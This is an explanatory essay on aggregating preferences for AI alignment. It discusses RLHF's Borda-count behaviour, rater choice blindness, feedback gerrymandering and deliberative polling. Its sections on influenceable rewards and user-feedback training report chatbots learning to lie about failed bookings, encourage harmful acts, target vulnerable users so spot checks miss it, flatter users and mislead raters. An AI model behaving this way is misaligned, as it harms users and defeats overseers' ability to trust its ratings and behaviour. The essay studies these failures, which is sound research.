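A defender of idealisation can call this a mistake in reasoning. People who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule multiply their initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, so the order in which they receive the evidence makes no difference. That would settle factual questions, such as how much a diploma pays. But Marta also has to decide how much to care about the farm. It is much less clear that arguments about this have a correct strength, so we can't assume that careful reasoners would all reach the same conclusion.

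In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows that it would have this effect on her, and that afterwards she would be glad to have read it. If her ideal self must know everything, it must have read the novel. She could just as reasonably call the novel brainwashing and say that her ideal self would avoid it.

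Whoever designs the idealisation makes these choices, including what goes on the reading list and when reflection stops. In the table, the person who chooses the first speaker determines the result, and can then tell the council that this is what Marta really wants. If the real Marta protests, the designer can answer that she is uninformed. Nobody has that power if the council takes her at her word.

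Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposed treating the programmers' procedure as a first draft that people's extrapolated selves could replace with a better one. But Carlsmith points out that people shaped by a procedure can easily end up approving of it. If brainwashing made someone care only about paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing because it led her to value paperclips. Letting the present Marta choose the procedure doesn't solve the problem either, because her upbringing also shaped whom she trusts.

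None of this matters much if most reasonable procedures give roughly the same answer. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If he is right, he can say that eating bricks would be a mistake for him, even though those selves disagree about much else. The council could likewise ask what Marta would want after hearing the speakers in many different orders, with different advisers and for different lengths of time, and act only on what nearly all the answers share. In every case, she would probably want to be able to read a contract and to know what jobs pay. The answers might well differ on whether she should study chemistry until she is eighteen, and then the council would have to fall back on what she says.

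This makes the designer less powerful, because they would have to bias most of the procedures, instead of one, to fake a consensus. It doesn't protect against a bias that all the procedures share. If everyone who designed the procedures had a diploma, a consensus that Marta should get one would be weak evidence, for the same reason that a majority is less reliable when many voters follow one source.

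Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that a small target can be easy to hit when people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. Engineers can tell when a design fails, however, because the aircraft crashes, and there may be no comparable test for a set of values. Rough agreement among procedures is therefore a good reason to avoid what nearly all of them reject, but a weaker reason to override what a person says she wants.

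### Where the preference came from

All of these methods could miss a successful brainwashing. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Ann, who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years, and her colleague Beth, who is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next morning, Beth approves of those values as much as Ann does. More information would not change either woman's values. Yet Mele thinks only Ann's are autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own.

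On a historical account of autonomy, whether a preference is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. John Christman proposed a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to that process, and if she can reflect on the process clearly and without deceiving herself.

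This answer fits the ordinary distinction between persuasion and manipulation better than the others do. Marta's new preference probably passes if the teacher told the truth and gave her time to argue. It may fail if the college secretly paid him for every pupil he recruited and she would have walked away had she known. Her old preference must pass the same test. She might look back on her parents' advice as honest and loving, or she might be angry that they hid the school's letters from her.

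Her upbringing also shaped the judgment she would use to decide this. A thoroughly indoctrinated person may approve of her indoctrination, which is why Christman requires that nothing should have impaired her ability to reflect. But defining unimpaired reflection raises some of the same problems as idealisation. Mele's account is also hard to apply to early childhood. Small children have little ability to assess their values, so their parents have little to bypass. That may explain why ordinary upbringing isn't brainwashing, but it gives little help in judging how children are influenced in the years when they acquire many of their values.

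A good preference can also have a bad history. Someone whose father bullied her into learning the piano might have resisted at the time but love playing now. It would be strange to discount her wish for a piano because of how it began. Christman later moved away from resistance and proposed asking whether a person would feel alienated from the desire when she thinks about its history, which handles the pianist's case better.

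People are also bad at reporting how their preferences formed, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, and election officials can't examine the histories of millions of voters' preferences. The historical view is easier to apply to methods of influence than to individual ballots, for instance by requiring recruiters to reveal who pays them.

### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. They think people construct preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people but do not settle it. Using informed preferences is only a partial fix, because people's values can also change through drift, a new way of life or a deliberate decision, and the later values need not be better informed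 than the earlier ones.

They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Their main example is a good assistant. It doesn't pretend to be certain about what a person wants, or about which option is better when a choice is hard. It helps her make an informed choice, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on her behalf.

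Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a model's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are usually judging how well an answer meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. This changes how developers should combine the ratings. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will teach the model that the insult is harmless. Developers may do better to give more weight to the people it targets, because they are likely to know more about its effects.

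For Marta, this approach replaces the question of what she really wants with the question of what her teacher and the council owe her. A good adviser tells her the truth about wages and dropout rates, makes sure she has heard the case for the farm, and leaves the choice to her. If the town also agreed that every child should be able to stay at school until eighteen, the council would build the school whichever of her preferences it believed.

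People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that norms are easier to agree on than a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences, and that people can use different AI systems where the effects on others are small. Where the effects are large, they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. But negotiation takes time and organisation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods could make inequality worse, because they depend on a group's social infrastructure for working out and communicating its values.

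A community can also agree on a bad standard. In the village where Marta's parents grew up, everyone may have agreed that a good daughter leaves school at fourteen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that social norms can be oppressive, and they favour standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. They also allow standards that people would hypothetically agree to. But to know what Marta could reasonably reject or would agree to, we again have to imagine a better-informed and freer Marta. Their ideal assistant also has to distinguish acceptable changes in a person's values from manipulation, and they admit that it isn't obvious how to do this.

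But these questions are narrower, so they are easier to settle. Marta's father and her teacher may never agree about what she should want, but they could still agree that the teacher must not invent wage figures, that he must say who pays him, and that Marta should have a few weeks to talk to her grandmother before she decides.

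## What happens when an AI system learns from feedback it can influence?

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, so the kinds of answers people like become more common. If those answers also change what people like, later ratings partly measure the chatbot's own influence.

### How ratings become scores

In RLHF, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. They then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

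Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the probability that a person chooses *a* is

exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))),

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that 73 per cent of people choose *a*, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Developers look for the scores that best fit the choices people made.

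Developers normally train a reward model on everyone's pooled choices, without labels showing who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people compare every pair of answers equally often.

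Suppose a chatbot can advise the housing cooperative to patch, re-tile or replace its roof, and the five members compare these answers according to their original rankings. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for re-tiling, 1.24 for patching and 0 for replacement.

| Comparison | Members who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Patching or re-tiling | 60% | 42% |
| Patching or replacement | 60% | 78% |
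| Re-tiling or replacement | 100% | 82% |

A chatbot trained on these scores would recommend re-tiling, although most members prefer patching. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and re-tiling's unanimous win over replacement raises its score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

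The scores also depend on which pairs are compared. If more than half of the comparisons are between patching and re-tiling, and the rest are split evenly, patching gets the higher score. A developer could therefore change the chatbot's advice without changing anyone's mind. In practice, the pairs often come from the chatbot's own answers, which change during training, so the Borda result is only a rough guide to real systems.

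A comparison also doesn't record how much someone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and the other 20 per cent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points, but four comparisons in five go against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, though, since a few people may want something dangerous very strongly.

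Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Judging answers by the bottom of their predicted range cut this to 13 per cent and made the model only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

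The Bradley-Terry formula can also turn a small change of opinion on an almost unanimous question into a large change in the predicted answer to another question. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a case in which 99 per cent of people prefer *a* to *c* and 2 per cent prefer *c* to *b*. If nobody compares *a* with *b*, the formula implies that 67 per cent would prefer *a*. If the 99 per cent drops to 98, the prediction falls to 50 per cent, and if it rises to 99.99, the prediction rises to 99.5. (The paper prints 96 per cent for the last figure, but its formula gives 99.5.) Asking people to compare *a* with *b* directly would reduce the problem.

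### Do raters notice when their choice changes?

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wenbin Wu tested whether people who rate AI answers are as likely to miss a swapped choice as people were in the earlier experiments with faces and political opinions. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of their choices, they saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

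Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some of these people probably noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine participants described it in a closing questionnaire but had never objected to it. They may have thought it was a software fault. The sample is also small, and the reported confidence interval of 86 to 94 per cent assumes that the 200 swaps were independent, although each person contributed four.

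The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. There is some separate evidence that the choices were unreliable. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip, though some of that disagreement must come from differences in taste.

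Language models used in place of the raters have a different weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always objected. But when a user correctly described a model's choice and then urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, and reversing 33 per cent halved it for a larger one. The usual measure of quality is how often the reward model prefers the same answer as the raters, and this fell by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. A developer who watched only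 that measure could easily miss the problem.

Halving the gap does limited harm, because the preferred option still scores higher. If 80 per cent of people prefer *a* to *b* and a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, 68 per cent of the labels still favour *a*, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

Influence in one direction does more damage than random error. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer *a*. Reversing a fifth of all labels at random leaves *a* with 56 per cent, but persuading a fifth of *a*'s supporters to switch leaves it with 48, and *b* wins. Wu also found that reversing the 30 per cent of labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's usefulness, while reversing the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. People are probably also easiest to influence on close pairs.

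### An AI that profits from changing Bob

A chatbot has little opportunity to influence a rater who compares two answers and moves on, but much more to influence someone it talks to for months. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of influence.

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change that state of mind as well as the world. The same action may then score badly by the preferences the person has today and well by those she will have next month.

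Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can either show him some or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original preferences. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so from the third step it is higher than the total for doing nothing. After ten steps it is 800. Under Bob's original preferences, the same ten steps would total −1,000.

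An AI trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment would therefore do best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if the AI can only score best by making the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. This incentive can arise without the developers intending it. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly the same objective as Bob's AI, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

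We can't tell from the scores alone that the influence is bad. Someone who hates her first run and then comes to love running could have the same scores as Bob, and most people would welcome an assistant that got her started.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive for an AI to influence people. A short horizon removes some, since an AI that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But it doesn't prevent harmful influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so an AI with a short horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

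### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ mainly in which of a person's preferences count. The table shows each objective applied to Bob over ten steps, starting before he has seen any conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best-scoring treatment of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each step | Convert him |
| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone |
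| Initial | Those he started with | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Convert him |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each step, but the AI may not alter their course | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone |

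Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but all five go wrong in other cases. The myopic objective, for example, rewards clickbait and makes the AI less useful because it can't plan ahead.

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Regular retraining might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for more of the same. Optimizing for initial preferences can also push people away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

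The final objective gives the AI the most freedom to influence people, although it seems to respect hindsight. The AI benefits from converting Bob even if there is only one step, because only Bob's opinion after he is converted counts. Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Two of the objectives depend on how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. The natural shifts objective lets preferences develop as they would have anyway, rather than freezing them. But the AI gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have had alone, and it would still push the poet into a life he hates. The constrained objective forbids the AI from changing the natural course of preferences at all, which leaves it nothing to do in most of the examples. This would also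 rule out the kind of influence a good therapist has.

A privileged objective works well if the designer chooses the right preferences, but it is hard to know which preferences are right. Coherent extrapolated volition is one proposal of this kind.

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the permitted actions, the AI picks one to which no alternative is better according to some of those preferences without being worse according to others. This protects Bob, but it would also stop the AI from encouraging the reluctant runner, because her present self objects to the first run.

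These simple examples show that every objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, which makes the task easier than it really is. They remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends whose preferences change.

### Does training find these strategies?

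An objective can reward manipulation without the model ever learning to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether a model does learn it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training. It talked with users played by other language models, which rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot further on those ratings and started again.

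They chose four situations in which they expected trouble, and the chatbot learned to behave badly in all of them:

- When users were tempted by drugs or violence and liked encouragement, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed in a way users couldn't see, it told them the booking had worked, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
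- When users asked political questions, it agreed with the views they implied, however extreme.

This happened within a few rounds. In the first situation, the researchers also ran a version in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to pick out those users and gave everyone else sensible advice, so an ordinary spot check could easily miss the problem. The trained chatbot often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

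Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training barely reduced the harm, even though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation.

These experiments show what behavior training can produce when the ratings reward it, but not how often real users give such ratings. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to identify, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up of the smoking example unrealistic. That example is also the only one of the four that closely resembles the case of Bob. In the others, the chatbot earned good ratings by lying or by giving people what they already wanted, so it exploited their preferences more than it changed them.

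There is some evidence involving real people that RLHF can teach models to mislead human raters into giving incorrect feedback on factual and programming questions (Wen and others, 2024, cited by Williams and colleagues). Misleading raters changes what they believe about an answer, and so which answer they choose, even if what they want stays the same.

### Telling people what they want to hear

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models protected the user's self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points. They sided with whichever party was asking in 48 per cent of moral conflicts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that AI systems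 also approve of users' unsafe or unethical actions more often than people do.

Raters seem an obvious cause of sycophancy. In one large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a bias makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

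Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting the user, training with *β* = 1 raises the share to 54 per cent, and training with *β* = 2 raises it to 76 per cent. If correcting the user scores one point more, training with *β* = 1 lowers the share to 14 per cent. Because training can only amplify a tendency that is already there, a chatbot that agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first would rise to less than 3 per cent with *β* = 1, even if agreeing scored one point more.

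Corrections may score better on average than flattering answers, but if a few flattering answers score extremely well, strong training will favour those. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. To use it, a developer would need some way to recognise when a user is wrong.

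The newest evidence suggests that preference training, in which developers train a model on preferred and rejected answers, is often not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. The table shows how much sycophancy changed during preference training, in percentage points.

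| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Flatters the user when giving advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine cases, and the average change was only 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had trained on general text and then on example answers to imitate. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3's developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, a stage that used no human ratings.

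This is compatible with the theory, which predicts a rise only when the rewards favour agreement. Human ratings may also have had an indirect effect, because many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training. In all three families, the preferred answers also matched the model's internal pattern for sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did. Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models. The results are also little evidence about a chatbot trained on ratings from its own users, the situation that worries Carroll and Williams.

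### What deployed systems have done

Deployed chatbots flatter people, and companies have trained some of them on signals from users. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Carroll and colleagues would expect sycophancy and clickbait from objectives that reward influence.

But a chatbot can flatter someone without changing what she wants. None of these studies shows that a deployed system has learned to change people's preferences because the changed preferences are easier to satisfy. To show that, researchers would have to compare two systems that differ only in whether they learned from their users' ratings. They would have to find that preferences changed more among users of the system that learned, and in a direction that improved its ratings.

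Such a system is plausible. Hackenburg's team made chatbots more persuasive by choosing their replies with a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion. Training can therefore increase influence when developers reward it directly. Flattery may also change people as a side effect. Yang and colleagues cite research in which talking to sycophantic models made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. That result is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which GPT-4 could weaken people's confidence in their political views but not strengthen it, and explaining the difference would require more experiments.

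### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so developers should govern how those preferences change. Their model resembles Carroll's but keeps track of a person's beliefs separately. It also distinguishes what the AI does from how designers present it, since a menu or a default can influence people too. The AI tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, within five limits:

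- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of what happened when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

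Having several limits helps because each can rule out influence that another would allow. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion when he looked back, so a test of reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as the final objective. A test of epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories were false. Encouraging the reluctant runner would pass both tests, and the AI could do so if the limit on influence was high enough.

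Much depends on details that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, including how to measure a change in preferences and how much change to allow. Their formula for bounded influence adds up, over time, the gap between a person's preferences and the ones she would have had otherwise, so any permanent change, even a welcome one, eventually exceeds a fixed limit. If a tutor gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics that shifts her preferences by 10 points on some scale, the total is 10 after a week and 520 after a year.

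For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI's influence with that of a human tutor instead of with having no tutor. But whoever chooses the comparison decides how much influence counts as normal. Kanwal and Tran also recognise that doing nothing is a bad standard when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because respecting those preferences may leave that person less free.

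The limits are also hard to enforce, because nobody can observe a person's preferences directly, and asking about them can change the answer. Knowing what one person would have wanted without the AI is even harder. Even the eight-week experiment with a slanted chatbot, with thousands of participants, gave only a rough estimate of the average effect. A company could withhold a system from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, but an average over all users could easily hide manipulation that affected only one person in fifty.

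## What makes a collective decision harder to manipulate?

Someone can rig a collective decision without changing anybody's preferences. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) describes three ways to do this in an AI system that is supposed to follow a society's values. The designers decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they can make each decision with a particular result in mind.

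Deciding who counts would become more pressing if AI systems got a say, since the owner of one could outvote everybody else by copying it onto more computers. Measuring people's values goes wrong when the questions are loaded or the wrong people answer them. Some researchers now survey language models set up to imitate real people. Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that such surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Even a well-meaning developer who relied on them would misjudge what those groups want. When combining values, a developer could give some people's ratings more weight, much as politicians redraw electoral districts so that their own voters count for more.

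Designers who want a particular result may be able to get it with a defensible method. They could count only people alive today or include future generations, use people's present views or the views they would reach after reflection, and weigh everyone equally or favour those who care most. Baum points out that designers could work out which of these options gives the result they want, then justify it on principle. People can't settle these choices by voting, because they would first have to decide who votes and how to count the votes.

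Baum applies the word "manipulation" to any action that shifts the collective result in the actor's favour, including honest argument and the teaching of ethics, so some of what he calls manipulation is good. His example is the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who counted. He offers three tests of whether a change is good: whether the existing collective process supports it, whether it improves the way the process counts, measures or combines values, and whether it is good by an ethical standard that doesn't depend on anyone's votes. The tests can give different results. An all-male electorate might have rejected women's suffrage, which would then have failed the first test but passed the second. If only the living count, the second test alone would give no reason to object to killing one's opponents. Baum therefore thinks that a system built on society's values also needs an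 ethical standard independent of those values.

### Choosing who rates what

*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that a developer can steer an AI model by choosing who rates which answers, even if every rater is honest. Suppose Alice calls 80 per cent of a chatbot's health answers and 30 per cent of its political answers unsafe, while Bob calls 40 per cent of the health answers and 70 per cent of the political answers unsafe. Averaged across the two topics, they are equally strict. If Alice rates a political answer and Bob rates a health answer, the expected number of "unsafe" verdicts is 0.7. If they swap, it is 1.5. An auditor who only counted how many answers each person rated would miss the difference, because each person rates one answer in both cases.

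Liu and colleagues tested this using existing safety judgments from 104 people. A program used each person's past judgments to predict how they would judge 104 new answers. It then assigned three people to each answer and three answers to each person, with a fixed balance of men and women. The researchers then trained a language model on the assigned people's real judgments. When the assignments ignored past judgments, the model flagged 15.6 per cent of the answers in a separate test set as unsafe. When the program chose assignments to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible, the model flagged 72.4 per cent.

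With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0 to 5 per cent, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. In another test, 48 people had rated how hazardous situations in short videos looked. Steering moved a model's average rating up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

One safeguard is to assign some items to raters by a rule that ignores past judgments. In the video test, this narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down, without anyone having to do more work. Limiting how many items of each kind a person rates helped less reliably.

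Assigning raters to items without regard to their past judgments would prevent this kind of steering, but with only three raters per item, the results would still depend partly on chance. In one of the larger datasets, models trained on different such assignments disagreed on 13 per cent of decisions. A developer could train several models and keep the one he liked best, unless he had to commit to an assignment in advance.

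### Letting a random sample talk it over

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the interview questions again.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses nine deliberative polls to test whether discussion makes preferences easier to combine. When preferences are single-peaked, majorities cannot be circular, and under a median rule nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Real groups seldom fit this pattern perfectly, so the paper measures the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single left-to-right ordering of the options.

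That share rose by 10 percentage points on average across 13 issues. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should generate its electricity, and by 12 points on moderately prominent ones. It fell by about half a point on the three most prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, presumably because people had already thought about them.

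Participants' agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues. Similarly, members of the housing cooperative might still disagree about the roof but now all see the choice as one between cheaper and more expensive repairs.

Learning seems to explain part of the change. The share rose by 15 points among participants who did best on factual questions afterwards, and by 5 points among the rest. This doesn't prove the learning caused the change, since people who learn more may differ in other ways.

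On eight of the 13 issues, the polls also changed which option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A method that can change so many results would be valuable to anyone who controlled the briefing papers or chose the experts. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the nine polls. This doesn't mean the companies slanted the polls, but it shows why people with opposing interests should have to approve the materials.

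The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects for a different reason: discussion can make groups more extreme. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he argues that people in like-minded groups mostly hear arguments for what they already believe, and want the rest of the group to think well of them. In an experiment he ran with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in anonymous answers.

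Results are more encouraging in deliberative polls, which mix people who disagree. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together than those in a control group. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) found no strong or regular tendency towards extremes in the small groups of 21 deliberative polls. Sunstein's objection therefore applies mainly to discussions among people who already agree.

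Random selection also makes it hard for a persuader to know in advance whom to target. But once the organisers have chosen a panel, the persuader has far fewer people to win over than in an electorate. If a panel of 500 favours an option by 52 to 48 per cent, changing ten members' minds is enough for a tie. If the decision is binding, the organisers should keep the members' names secret until the panel has met.

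### Who controls the mediator?

Moderated discussion is expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind built a language model to do some of a mediator's work. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

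The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly that matched the makeup of the British population. The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

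Hackenburg's team made chatbots more persuasive in much the same way, but their reward model predicted changes of opinion. If three drafts would all satisfy the group, an operator who secretly added a small bonus for his own position could always pick the one that suited him. The members would probably approve it, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that some would later defend it as their own view.

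Publishing all the drafts and their predicted rankings would make such a bias easier to find. The group could also vote on several drafts directly, or use mediators from rival developers. These measures would not help if the bias affected every draft, which might happen if one company had trained all the models.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add short corrections or context to other people's posts. Other users rate each note's helpfulness, and X shows a note publicly only if it wins support from people who usually disagree. As *Aggregation* explains, a program treats each rating roughly as a sum:

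rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's slant).

The program infers raters' positions and notes' slants from which raters rate notes alike, without any labels for which side each rater is on. If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the program attributes the difference to slant and counts only the remaining support towards the note's quality.

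Suppose 80 per cent of raters are on the left and 20 per cent on the right:

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Share of all raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 60% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

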